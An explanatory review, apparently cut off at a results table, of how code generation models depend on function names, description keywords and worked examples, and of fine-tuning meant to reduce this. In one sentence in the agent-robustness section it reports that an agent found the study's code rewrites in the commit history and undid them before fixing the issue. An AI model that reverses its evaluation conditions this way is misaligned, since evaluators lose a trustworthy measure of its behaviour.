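# Reducing name, description and example biases in code generation models after pretraining

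## Name, description and example biases, and how they are measured

A code generation model is a language model that writes a program in response to a request, called the prompt. In most research on these models, the prompt is an unfinished Python function with three parts. The signature gives the function's name and arguments. The description says in English what the function should do, usually in a docstring, a block of text just below the signature. Each worked example pairs an input with its correct output. The model writes the missing body, and researchers check whether it is correct by running unit tests, short programs that call the finished function and check what it returns.

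A model gets most of its ability from pretraining, during which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of prose and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected dataset. Post-training includes fine-tuning and any other training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

The parts of a prompt often overlap. For example, the function name `reverse_list`, a description that asks for a reversed list and an example that shows one all convey the same task. A programmer could still write the function if one of the three were missing, but a model may fail. A model has name bias if it relies on the function's name, so that it solves a problem but fails after someone renames the function. It has description bias if it relies on particular words in the description and fails when they are removed or changed, even though the rest of the prompt still implies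 them. It has example bias if it relies on the worked examples and fails without them. A perturbation is any change to the prompt or code that should leave the task the same, and the clean prompt is the original. Social bias in generated code, such as stereotypes about groups of people, is a different subject.

Researchers have tried to reduce these biases after pretraining by fine-tuning on altered prompts, adding training losses that compare original and altered code, using reinforcement learning, repairing the prompt, and editing the model's weights. The main uncertainty for all of these methods is whether a model trained against some perturbations also handles kinds it was not trained on. The answer depends on what the tests for bias detect.

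Most of those tests use two sets of problems, HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 hand-written problems with about eight unit tests each. MBPP has 974 short, beginner-level tasks with about three tests each and no worked examples in the prompt.

### Three blocks of a prompt

Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, split each prompt into name, description and example blocks, and linked each block to a suspected cause of failure. For MBPP, they generated three worked examples per problem from the reference solutions, so that both benchmarks had all three blocks.

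The name block contains the function's name and the names and types of its arguments. If a model fails when the function is given a meaningless name, the researchers infer that it had been reproducing code memorised under the old name. They could check this directly for CodeParrot, a small model with public training data. Given a function called `tostring` and a description asking for an element's string representation, CodeParrot wrote `str(element.toxml())`. That call suits only XML documents, and the researchers found it in a file of XML utilities in the training data. When they renamed the function `func`, the model wrote `str(element)`, which is correct. Here the familiar name caused the error, but the researchers suspect that the same reliance on memorised code explains why models fail when a familiar name is removed.

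Models are suspected of preferring familiar wording in the description block. One problem gives two strings of ones and zeros and asks for their binary XOR (a digit-by-digit comparison that gives 1 where the digits differ) as a string. The altered description omits the words "two strings", "binary" and "as a string", which a reader can infer from the argument types, the return type and the example. Bloom, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, solved the unaltered version, but on the altered one it wrote a program that reads each string as an ordinary decimal number. The program happens to give the right answer on the example in the prompt, but for "10" and "11" it returns "1" instead of "01".

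The example block is meant to reveal poor reasoning. The idea is that a description often leaves a model with several partly suitable programs, and the examples help it choose between them. Without examples, the model still produces code on the right theme but combines the pieces wrongly.

This scheme gives four basic alterations. Renaming replaces the function's name with `func` in both the signature and the examples, so the examples don't reveal the old name. Other replacements, such as "action" and "XYZ", gave the same results. "Drop one" deletes a single keyword from the description and repeats the test for each keyword, about four per problem. "Drop all" deletes every removable keyword at once. "Drop examples" deletes the example block. Further tests combine renaming with each kind of deletion, but none removes description words and examples together, because too little might remain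 to define the task.

KeyBERT, a small language model for extracting keywords, picks out words and word pairs from the description as candidates for removal. A candidate can be removed only if its embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with at least one of the words "Python", "programming", "code" and "variable". It must also have a close match, again above 0.7, elsewhere in the prompt. For a word that names a data type, such as "list" or "integer", a value of that type in the signature or the examples also counts as a match. If a keyword occurs more than once, the first occurrence stays.

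For a function that must reverse a list and return its second item, KeyBERT proposes the keywords "reverse", "list", "return" and "second". "Second" is discarded as a candidate for removal because it is too remote from coding. "Reverse" and "return" are close enough, but nothing else in the prompt repeats them, so they stay in the description. Only "list" can be removed, because the function's name contains it, the argument has the type list and the examples show lists. "Drop one" and "drop all" therefore produce the same prompt here. Renaming the function to `func` as well removes one source of the missing word, but the argument type and the examples still supply it. A programmer could solve all of these versions, which is why a model's failure is read as bias.

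### Pass rates and their fall

The usual score for generated code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, an experimenter generates n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and averages over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

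The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If three of ten programs are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53.

The relative drop expresses the damage from a perturbation as a share of what the model could do before:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{perturbed}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

A fall from 50% to 40% is thus a relative drop of 20%, and so is a fall from 5% to 4%. For a weak model, a large relative drop can come from failing just a few more problems.

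Mouselinos and colleagues tested models from five families dating from 2021 and 2022: CodeParrot, InCoder, CodeGen, Bloom and Codex. Renaming the function cut pass rates by 19% on average. Dropping one keyword cut them by 15%, dropping all keywords by 22% and dropping the examples by 15%. Renaming the function and dropping the examples together cut them by 25%, while renaming it and dropping all keywords cut them by about 40%. They also fine-tuned models on prompts altered in these ways. These figures are now dated, but later work followed the same pattern.

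Codex v2, OpenAI's code model of the time and the strongest of the group, gives a concrete case.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval pass@1 | Relative drop | MBPP pass@1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | 49.4% | – | 60.1% | – |
| Rename to `func` | 44.5% | 10% | 57.9% | 4% |
| Drop one keyword | 36.0% | 27% | 56.0% | 7% |
| Drop all keywords | 37.1% | 25% | 52.1% | 13% |
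| Drop examples | 41.4% | 16% | 48.8% | 19% |
| Rename and drop one keyword | 29.8% | 40% | 51.2% | 15% |
| Rename and drop all keywords | 24.2% | 51% | 47.2% | 21% |
| Rename and drop examples | 34.1% | 31% | 42.6% | 29% |

Codex v2 depended on function names much less than the average model did. CodeGen-Mono, a 6-billion-parameter model with extra training on Python, lost 30% of its HumanEval score and 43% of its MBPP score when only the function names were changed. Renaming made Codex v2 less likely to write a correct program on the first try, but with a hundred attempts per problem its HumanEval score fell only from 91.4% to 90.4%. Dropping all keywords lowered the same score to 73.7%. Missing keywords hurt Codex v2's performance more than missing examples did on HumanEval, while the reverse was true on MBPP.

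On HumanEval, renaming lowered Codex v2's score by 4.9 points and dropping all keywords lowered it by 12.3, but doing both lowered it by 25.2, well above the sum. The model could rely on either the name or the description when the other was altered, so removing one hint at a time understates how much it needs at least one of them.

### Whether the task stays the same

All of this assumes that the altered prompt still defines the same task. Some of the published examples put that in doubt.

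In the HumanEval problem `iscube`, the clean description asks for a function that takes an integer and returns True if it is the cube of some integer. The altered version asks for a function that "takes a and returns True if a cube of some integer number". In `solve`, an instruction to reverse the case of each letter loses its verb and becomes "If s[i] is a letter, case from lower to upper". The missing verb was the first "reverse" in the description, so it should have stayed under the filter's own rule. A careful reader can still work out both tasks from the examples, but the altered sentences are ungrammatical, so a failure on them could reflect reliance on a keyword, difficulty with broken English, or both.

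Missing examples are harder to assess because removing them can also remove part of the specification. The description of `remove_vowels` asks for a string without its vowels, and only the examples make explicit that capital vowels count. Codex v2 solved the clean prompt, but without the examples it removed only lower-case vowels. That is a careless reading of "vowels", but the prompt was also less complete.

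A few of the illustrations are also weak because the program printed as correct is wrong. The one for `iscube` rejects −1, which the prompt lists as a cube. The `has_close_elements` task is to say whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, but the programs printed for the clean and altered prompts both compare only adjacent elements, and both fail the second example in the clean prompt. These errors do not affect the pass rates, which come from unit tests, but the printed cases are poor evidence for what goes wrong inside a model.

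To test whether their changes preserved the prompts' meaning, Mouselinos and colleagues drew 200 problems from the two benchmarks and had Codex v2 compute the log probability of each prompt before and after alteration. They reasoned that a language model would assign a much lower probability to a damaged prompt. Similarity to the original prompts was 98.5% after renaming, 95.3% after removing keywords, and 94.6% after both changes. The last figure fell to 78.4% when they switched off the check for a close match elsewhere in the prompt.

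The filter keeps the text natural, but natural text can still describe a different task. For example, a prompt that asked for the smallest number instead of the largest would score almost perfectly. The score was not computed for dropped examples, because deleting that many tokens changes the log probability regardless of what they mean. The evidence is therefore strongest for name bias, since renaming the function to `func` leaves the description and examples intact (and a few HumanEval names are misleading about the task anyway). It is weaker for description bias and weakest for example bias.

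### ReCode and the worst case

A user's prompt may include every hint but contain a typo or an unusual phrase. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for this kind of variation, with more than 30 perturbations in four classes.

Description perturbations include typos, random capitals, synonyms, changed tenses and translation into German and back. Function name perturbations turn `find_char_long` into `findCharLong`, `finf_char_long` or `discover_char_long`. Syntax and format perturbations apply to a different task, in which the prompt already contains the first half of a correct solution. Syntax perturbations rewrite that code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a for loop into a while loop, renaming a variable or inserting code that never runs. Format perturbations add blank lines, swap tabs and spaces, split a long line or turn the docstring into comments.

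Because many of these changes are random, Wang and colleagues created five versions of each prompt for each perturbation and scored the worst case. Let s be the number of versions. The model generates n programs for every version, and r_s(x) counts the rounds, out of n, in which it solved all s versions of problem x. The robust pass rate is then

$$\text{RP}_s@k=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-r_s(x)}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

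When the model generates one program per version, as in the main experiments, the robust pass rate is the share of problems that the model solves in every version. "Robust Drop" is the relative drop from the clean pass rate to the robust pass rate. "Robust Relative" counts changes in both directions, so it also includes problems that the model fails on the clean prompt but solves on a perturbed one.

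CodeGen-16B-mono, the largest model tested, solved 30.5% of HumanEval problems on clean prompts. It solved 21.3% of problems under all perturbations of the function name, a relative drop of 30%, and 12.8% under all perturbations of the description, a drop of 58%. With half a solution in the prompt, it solved 54.9% of problems before syntax perturbations and 15.9% after, a drop of 71%. Larger models within a family had higher robust pass rates, but more of their answers flipped between right and wrong.

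These drops look much worse than those Mouselinos and colleagues reported, but much of the difference comes from how failures are counted. The description class has ten perturbations with five versions each, and a model that fails any of these fifty prompts is counted as failing the problem. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing on each version of a problem it normally solves, it would pass all fifty only 36% of the time. This way of counting also makes the classes hard to compare with each other, since the function-name class has only six perturbations.

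Human ratings support ReCode's claim that its perturbed prompts keep their meaning, and they are better evidence than a plausibility score. Five people who knew Python rated 150 pairs of clean and perturbed prompts, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. One published perturbation, however, replaces "string" with "chain" and asks for words that "equal at least 4 character long". Under a worst-case score, one such prompt is enough to make a model fail a problem.

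ReCode also measures something narrower than the three biases. The purpose of a function called `finf_char_long` is still recognizable from its name, so a model that relies entirely on the name could pass. The benchmark deletes no keywords and leaves the worked examples in place. A model with a good score tolerates noisy hints but may still depend on them completely.

### Attributing effects to parts of the prompt

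Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, approach the question using causal inference. In their causal model, the description, the code, the natural-language content of names and the worked examples each influence whether the generated program is correct. Part of that influence runs through the meaning of the prompt, represented by two unobserved variables, one for the meaning of the code and one for the meaning of the English. They regard any influence that bypasses meaning as spurious.

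The total effect of a part of the prompt is the accuracy (here pass@1) on the full prompt minus the accuracy without that part. Names are replaced with a standard name rather than removed. The direct effect is the accuracy on the full prompt minus the accuracy after changing the part but keeping its meaning. The changes were to insert code that never runs, add a meaningless prefix to the function's name, and replace the equality in each example with two inequalities, "at least" and "at most". The method assumes that no outside factor influences both the prompt and the result.

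They applied it to GPT-4 Turbo, WizardCoder-15B and Llama-3-8B, using HumanEval+ and a version of MBPP+ with function headers added. Both add more tests to the older benchmarks. The total effects, in percentage points lost, were as follows.

| Model and benchmark | Full prompt | Without description | Without meaningful name | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval+ | 81.7% | 42.1 | 18.9 | 5.5 |
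| GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP+ | 72.7% | 19.1 | 42.9 | 12.3 |
| WizardCoder, HumanEval+ | 53.1% | 30.5 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| WizardCoder, MBPP+ | 52.6% | 13.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3, HumanEval+ | 55.5% | 33.5 | 11.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3, MBPP+ | 58.6% | 16.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The name column comes close to measuring name bias. GPT-4 Turbo's MBPP+ score fell more when the function name was standardised than when the description was removed. The description column does not measure description bias, because deleting the whole description may remove information that the rest of the prompt does not supply.

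Some of that loss may have little to do with reasoning. When the names were removed, the share of runtime errors among GPT-4 Turbo's failures on MBPP+ rose by 32 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers fell by 31. Gupta and colleagues also found that the model sometimes restored the original function name, in 7.2% of MBPP+ problems and 11.5% of HumanEval+ problems. A correct program with the original name would fail any test that calls the new one. Restored names could explain only part of the 43-point fall, but they also suggest contamination. A model can hardly restore a name it has not memorised along with the problem, so the benchmark was probably in the training data.

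The examples had the largest direct effect in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. For WizardCoder on HumanEval+, rewriting the examples as inequalities lowered the score by 12.2 points, the same drop as deleting them. The prefix on the function's name lowered scores by between 0.5 and 3 points. One HumanEval+ problem is worth 0.6 points, so several of the smaller effects amount to two or three problems.

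### Sensitivity in newer models and agents

In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues, a different team from ReCode's, generated 12,834 altered versions of the HumanEval prompts and had five open models write ten programs for each. The best of the five, DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter code model, scored 68.0% on unaltered prompts. Its score was 67.2% with typos in the function's name, 64.8% with synonyms in the name, 60.1% with paraphrased descriptions and 56.3% with the examples removed. Removing the examples thus caused a relative drop of 17%, close to the average for the models of 2021 and 2022.

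Other models behaved differently. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.6% to 54.9% without examples, but to 50.4% when the prompt contained additional ones. Some alterations raised scores. Replacing variable names with synonyms raised the score of DeepSeek's model by two points, and CodeLlama rose from 22.0% to 41.7% when GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions to fit the signature and examples better. Such rewriting clarifies the task and may add information, so the gain is little evidence of bias. It does show that a score on clean prompts depends on their particular wording, and that a model can fail because that wording is poor.

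Most of this work is in Python, though Gupta and colleagues also included 55 Java problems. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extends ReCode's perturbations to Java, C++ and JavaScript. It uses more than 700 tests per problem on average, compared with about seven in the earlier multilingual benchmark. All six models tested, including the newest, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, lost accuracy in all three languages, with the smallest losses in Java and the largest in C++. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and in several cases they were more brittle than smaller ones. The evidence that the perturbations preserved meaning is weaker than the average ratings suggest. Two annotators rated the similarity of clean and perturbed prompts at about 0.95 out of 1, but their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only between 0.06 and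 0.26, although kappa tends to be low when nearly every rating is high.

The models in these two studies are small. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of larger models working as agents, which search a repository, edit files and run commands over many steps. They took 54 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and rewrote the surrounding code with 14 transformations that preserve its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B each ran in two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. For every issue, the agent made 20 attempts on the original repository and one on each of 20 rewritten variants, which separates the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation between runs.

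Success rates fell slightly in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by at most 6.7 percentage points. Six of these falls were statistically significant, whereas with 95% intervals chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16. The largest loss, for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, came mostly from three issues. No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen, for example, lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other. The cost of a successful run rose in more combinations than the failure rate did, by 4% to 23% on SWE-bench Verified.

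Mahmud and colleagues tested these agents differently from the earlier models. They altered the repository but not the issue description, so their result does not measure name, description or example bias in the prompt. The transformation closest to a test of these biases copies strings from the issue description into dead code elsewhere in the repository. In one run, Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the issue and was sidetracked by the copied strings. In another, MiniMax M2.5 found the changes in the commit history and undid them before starting on the fix.

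## Fine-tuning on problems with hints removed

The most direct way to reduce a model's reliance on a hint is to train it on problems that lack the hint. Mouselinos and colleagues tried this with the same alterations they had used to measure bias. They renamed functions and deleted keywords and worked examples in MBPP problems, fine-tuned small models on the altered problems, and tested the models on HumanEval, which shares no problems with MBPP.

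### The training recipe

One of the paper's problems asks for a function, `square_nums`, that squares each number in a list using a lambda function (a short function without a name). The altered version calls the function `func` and omits the words "in a list", though the examples still make it obvious that the input is a list. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Bloom solved the original problem, but on the altered one it wrote a loop that increments a counter and never squares anything. Augmented fine-tuning gives the model an altered prompt like this one with a correct program, and trains the model to be more likely to produce that program in response.

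The researchers calculated the training loss only on the tokens of the solution. If $\tilde{x}$ is the altered prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the correct program, the loss for one problem has the form

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid \tilde{x},y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model is not directly trained to write descriptions with missing words. It also does not compare the model's answers to the clean and altered versions of a problem.

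Mouselinos and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CodeParrot, with 110 million, 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They used the AdamW optimizer, a standard algorithm for updating a model's weights, with a constant learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.01 and batches of 64 problems. They chose these settings after a grid search. They held out a random 10% of the data for validation and used the loss on it to decide when to stop training.

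As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning without the alterations. This clean fine-tuning should show whether any gain comes from the alterations or just from extra practice on short Python problems.

They tested every model on clean HumanEval prompts and on seven altered versions. For pass@1 they generated one program per problem at a temperature of 0.2, and for pass@100 they generated a hundred at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the output more varied. The published scores are averages of 15 runs with different random seeds.

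The paper does not report the proportions of the different alterations in the training data, whether clean prompts were mixed in, or how many updates each model received. These details matter for interpreting the results.

### How much of the loss returned

A useful measure of success is the share of the lost performance that fine-tuning restored:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{before}}}$$

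Here $P_{\text{before}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are the scores on altered prompts before and after augmented fine-tuning, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the original model's score on clean prompts. The table gives the pass@100 results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the prompt | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Augmented fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% | – |
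| Rename to `func` | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 25% |
| Drop one keyword | 13.2% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 20% |
| Drop all keywords | 11.1% | 11.1% | 12.3% | 18% |
| Drop examples | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 23% |
| Rename and drop one keyword | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 12% |
| Rename and drop all keywords | 8.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 6% |
| Rename and drop examples | 11.8% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 32% |

Augmented fine-tuning raised the score on every type of altered prompt without changing the score on the original prompts, but most of the loss remained. Renaming had lowered the score by 5.3 points, and fine-tuning restored 1.3 of them, about a quarter. The model recovered least on prompts with a new function name and no removable keywords, where its score had fallen most. A later paper, *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), reports that fine-tuning on anonymised names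 also closed only part of the gap on a different task, summarising code.

The pass@1 gains were much smaller. After renaming, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.8% to 3.9%, or from about 6.2 to 6.4 of the 164 problems. Over 15 runs, that is two or three more correct programs out of 2,460, but because the published scores are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from none to five. The largest pass@1 gain for any CodeParrot model was half a point, or about 0.8 of a problem, when the 350-million-parameter model's score rose from 3.0% to 3.5% on renamed functions with one keyword missing.

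The pass@100 gain after renaming means that about two more problems had at least one correct program among a hundred attempts. A user would benefit only with a way to find that program, such as a good set of tests. Someone who asks for a single program would hardly notice the change.

Clean fine-tuning had almost no effect on any of the three models. Of their 48 scores, 36 stayed the same to the first decimal place and the other 12 fell slightly. The largest fall was 0.6 points, in the smallest model's pass@100 on clean prompts. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the alterations produced the gains, rather than additional training on MBPP.

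The control is weak, though, because clean fine-tuning seems to have barely changed the models. MBPP has fewer than a thousand problems, so one pass through an unaltered training set in batches of 64 takes only about 14 updates, and the scores match closely despite random sampling. If the augmented dataset contained several altered copies of each problem, the augmented models may also have received more training. A control with the same number of updates would remove that difference.

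### Training without examples

Deleting the worked examples was the least successful of the single alterations. Before any fine-tuning, the two smaller CodeParrot models did as well on the first attempt without examples as with them, so they had no example bias to correct. After augmented fine-tuning, both scored 0.1 points lower on prompts without examples. Removing the examples had lowered the largest model's score by 0.4 points, and fine-tuning recovered none of that drop. With a hundred attempts, fine-tuning raised the scores by 0.3, 0.0 and 0.8 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

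The training data may be partly responsible. The researchers had added MBPP's worked examples to the prompts themselves, so deleting them returns each prompt to roughly its published form. An MBPP description averages only 235 characters, about half the length of one in HumanEval, and can omit details such as the output format. If the correct program depends on a detail that appeared only in the examples, training without them rewards the model for guessing. The experiment can't separate that effect from better use of the description.

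Mouselinos and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning changed the attention weights of a CodeParrot model, which they describe as having 330 million parameters. These weights determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. For two short problems, they compared the attention given to the name, the description, the examples and the code written so far, before and after fine-tuning. They found only minor differences and no clear pattern across the model's layers. Attention weights are an incomplete guide to how a model reaches an answer, so its reliance on hints may still have changed, but the evidence for reduced bias comes entirely from the pass rates.

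### Whether the gains are larger than chance

The researchers used a t-test at the 95% level to compare each model before and after augmented fine-tuning. The variation between runs gives some idea of which gains the test can detect. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, the paper reports a spread of ±0.2 points for pass@100 after renaming, well below the gain of 1.3 points. The spread for pass@1 was ±0.1 points, the same size as the gain. When all keywords were missing as well, the pass@100 spread was ±1.1 points, larger than the gain of 0.5 points.

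Repeated runs on the same problems cannot show how much the result depends on which problems the benchmark contains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this data noise from prediction noise, which arises when a model generates different answers to the same question. Averaging more runs reduces only prediction noise. By Wang's rule of thumb, a single comparison of two models that each solve about 12.5% of 164 problems has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. Averaging 15 runs reduces this error, and a model is probably more similar to its fine-tuned version than to an unrelated model, which would reduce it further. Even so, a gain of 1.3 points on these problems might not reappear on another set.

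The consistency of the results is better evidence that the effect is real. Across three models and seven alterations, pass@100 rose in 19 of 21 cases and stayed the same in the other two. These cases are not independent, because they share the same 164 problems and the results for each size come from the same training recipe. Even so, random variation alone would probably have lowered some of the scores. The pass@1 results are less consistent, rising in 12 cases, staying the same in seven and falling in two.

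### Whether larger models benefit more

Mouselinos and colleagues concluded that larger models gain more from the altered training data, in proportion to their size. They argue that a large model can already understand the tasks, and that harder training problems push it to use that ability instead of relying on hints. The averages over the seven alterations only partly support their conclusion.

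| CodeParrot model | Average pass@100 gain | Share of total pass@100 loss recovered | Average pass@1 gain | Pass@1 gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | 0.4 points | 9% | 0.1 points | 0.2 |
| 350 million parameters | 0.6 points | 17% | 0.1 points | 0.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.1 points | 18% | 0.1 points | 0.2 |

The average pass@100 gain rises with model size, and the largest model had the biggest gain for six of the seven alterations. But it had also lost more points to the alterations, and the share it recovered was almost the same as for the model with 350 million parameters. The pass@1 gains show no trend with size.

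Three models from one family are too few to establish a relationship with size, especially when even the largest solves only about seven HumanEval problems on its first attempt. The low scores reflect weak models rather than faulty tests. Hugging Face, which hosts CodeParrot, lists 3.99% pass@1 and 17.88% pass@100 for the largest model, close to the paper's 4.1% and 17.8%, and its figures for the smallest model match just as closely. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, a 2026 comparison, reports that an open model with 16 billion parameters scored 45.2% pass@1 and 92.0% pass@8 on a version of HumanEval that lets models reason before they answer. The CodeParrot results don't show how a model at that level would respond to the same training.

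### Adding long problem descriptions

In a second experiment, Mouselinos and colleagues added the 8,139 Python training problems from DeepMind Code Contests (DMCC), a collection of programming competition problems. The problem descriptions average 1,480 characters, more than six times the MBPP average. Their framework identifies about nine keywords per problem in DMCC, compared with four in MBPP. The models in the study solved almost none of the DMCC problems, so the researchers used DMCC only for training.

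They expected longer text to help because code models usually train on source files, which often contain many separate functions. A model trained this way may learn to rely mainly on the few lines nearest to the code it is writing. A competition problem spreads the necessary information over several paragraphs, so training on such problems might teach a model to use more of the prompt, and so to recover a missing keyword from elsewhere in it.

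Fine-tuning also helped the 560-million-parameter version of Bloom, which had been trained mainly as a general language model. Using altered MBPP problems alone recovered 16% of its total pass@100 loss, about as much as for the two larger CodeParrot models. Adding DMCC raised the share to 37%. For prompts with a new function name and no examples, pass@100 rose from 9.7% to 10.3% with MBPP alone and to 11.4% with both datasets, compared with 12.1% on clean prompts.

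Bloom's pass@1 gains were also larger than CodeParrot's. On renamed prompts, its score rose from 2.5% (4.1 problems) to 3.0% (4.9) with MBPP and to 3.6% (5.9) with both datasets. The latter equalled its score on clean prompts after the same training. The rise to 3.6% was the largest pass@1 gain in either experiment, but it amounts to fewer than two problems. Averaged over the seven alterations, training on both datasets added 0.9 of a problem. Bloom's score without examples stayed at 3.0% with either dataset.

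The control results are evidence against the researchers' explanation. Training Bloom on both datasets without alterations hardly changed its scores, so long descriptions helped only in combination with the alterations. With one keyword removed, Bloom reached 3.6% pass@1 and 10.9% pass@100 with or without DMCC in its training data. With all keywords removed, adding DMCC raised pass@1 from 2.4% to 2.9%.

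Bloom may instead have improved because it trained on many more altered problems, regardless of their length. Adding DMCC made the dataset about nine times as large, and the researchers also tripled the learning rate and increased the batch size from 64 to 256. Training on an equally large set of short altered problems would have separated the effect of length from the effect of the number of problems.

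The paper reports that Bloom scored 3.7% pass@1 and 12.1% pass@100 on clean prompts before fine-tuning, but *BLOOM* (2022), which introduced the model, lists 0.82% and 5.91% for the same size. The paper's figures are much closer to those for the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 4.03% and 12.75%. A different prompt format or way of generating programs might explain some of the gap, but the paper does not discuss it. The comparison before and after fine-tuning can still be valid, but it is less clear what kind of model it describes.

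Mouselinos and colleagues report that similar experiments with the three sizes of CodeParrot were "unfruitful", but they give no scores. They attribute this to differences in architecture and to CodeParrot's training data, which consisted only of Python code. Both explanations are plausible, and a model trained on little ordinary prose may be unable to learn much from long descriptions. But they tested neither, and the evidence for adding long descriptions comes from one small model.

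### New problems with familiar alterations

The fine-tuned models had not trained on HumanEval problems, so their gains cannot come from memorising MBPP solutions. However, the same framework produced the alterations for both training and testing. The experiment therefore shows some transfer to new problems but does not test transfer to unseen kinds of alteration, such as typos or paraphrased descriptions. The researchers warn that better scores on their altered prompts may not mean better performance in a real coding assistant.

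The tests that combine two alterations might have been a partial exception. If the training data contained only single alterations, a gain on these tests would show that the model could handle familiar alterations in new combinations. The paper does not describe the training mixture, so we cannot tell whether this was the case.

Renaming has a similar but smaller problem. A model could improve by getting used to the word `func` without relying any less on function names in general. Mouselinos and colleagues don't report testing the fine-tuned models with other replacement names.

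## Fine-tuning on prompts with typos and rewording

Clean fine-tuning barely changed the CodeParrot models, so Mouselinos and colleagues could not show how much robustness a model gains from ordinary training. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned small code models on about 30,000 programming tasks, with and without typos and rewording in the instructions, and then tested them on altered HumanEval and MBPP prompts. The models trained on altered instructions improved greatly, but those trained on unaltered instructions improved nearly as much.

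### Nine perturbations and 33 training sets

The study used three perturbations of characters, three of words and three of whole sentences. All nine also appear in ReCode, where Wang and colleagues illustrated them on an MBPP task whose original instruction begins "Write a function to find all words which are at least 4 characters long".

| Level | Perturbation | Part of the altered instruction |
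|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos | "Wrihe a function" |
| Character | Swapped letters | "4 chraacters long" |
| Character | Random capitals | "WriTe a fUnctiOn" |
| Word | Added synonym | "find discover all words" |
| Word | Replaced synonym | "in a chain" (for "in a string") |
| Word | Changed word endings | "Writes a functions to found all word" |
| Sentence | Translation into another language and back | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" |
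| Sentence | Past tense | "words which was at least" |
| Sentence | Future tense | "words which will be at least" |

Liu and colleagues altered only the English text, not the function names. Their experiment, like ReCode, covers only part of description bias because it tests whether a model can handle noisy words rather than missing ones.

Rewording can also change the task. One HumanEval problem asks whether a list "contains any two numbers that are closer to each other than the specified threshold". The altered version asks the model to check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", which could mean that every pair must be close. The worked examples rule out that reading, but a model that fails this problem may have read the sentence correctly. Two of the researchers reviewed the altered datasets, but the paper does not report how often the altered prompts kept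 their original meaning.

Liu and colleagues took their training method from SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues developed to make models write more secure programs (*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, 2024). SafeCoder uses instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of an instruction and a good response so that it learns to carry out requests instead of just continuing text. It combines ordinary pairs with examples of secure and insecure code. Liu and colleagues left out the security examples and used one of the ordinary sets, evo. This set has 30,087 programming tasks, 56% of them in Python.

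Each base model had 33 fine-tuned versions:

- one trained on the unaltered data (clean fine-tuning)
- nine trained on one perturbation each
- three trained on all the perturbations of one level
- one trained on all nine perturbations
- fifteen trained on mixtures of altered and unaltered instructions
- four trained on smaller or larger datasets

The researchers count six base models, including CodeLlama-7B twice, at different numerical precisions. The others are CodeGen-2B, StarCoderBase-1B, StarCoderBase-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Most models were trained for two passes through the data. With 16 examples per update, each pass takes about 1,900 updates, compared with about 14 for a pass through unaltered MBPP in the CodeParrot experiment, so clean fine-tuning is a much stronger control here.

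### Most of the gain came from clean fine-tuning

The main results are averages over the six base models on 161 HumanEval problems. The perturbed test prompts contained the same nine kinds of perturbation that the augmented models had been trained on.

| Training | Clean pass@1 | Perturbed pass@1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
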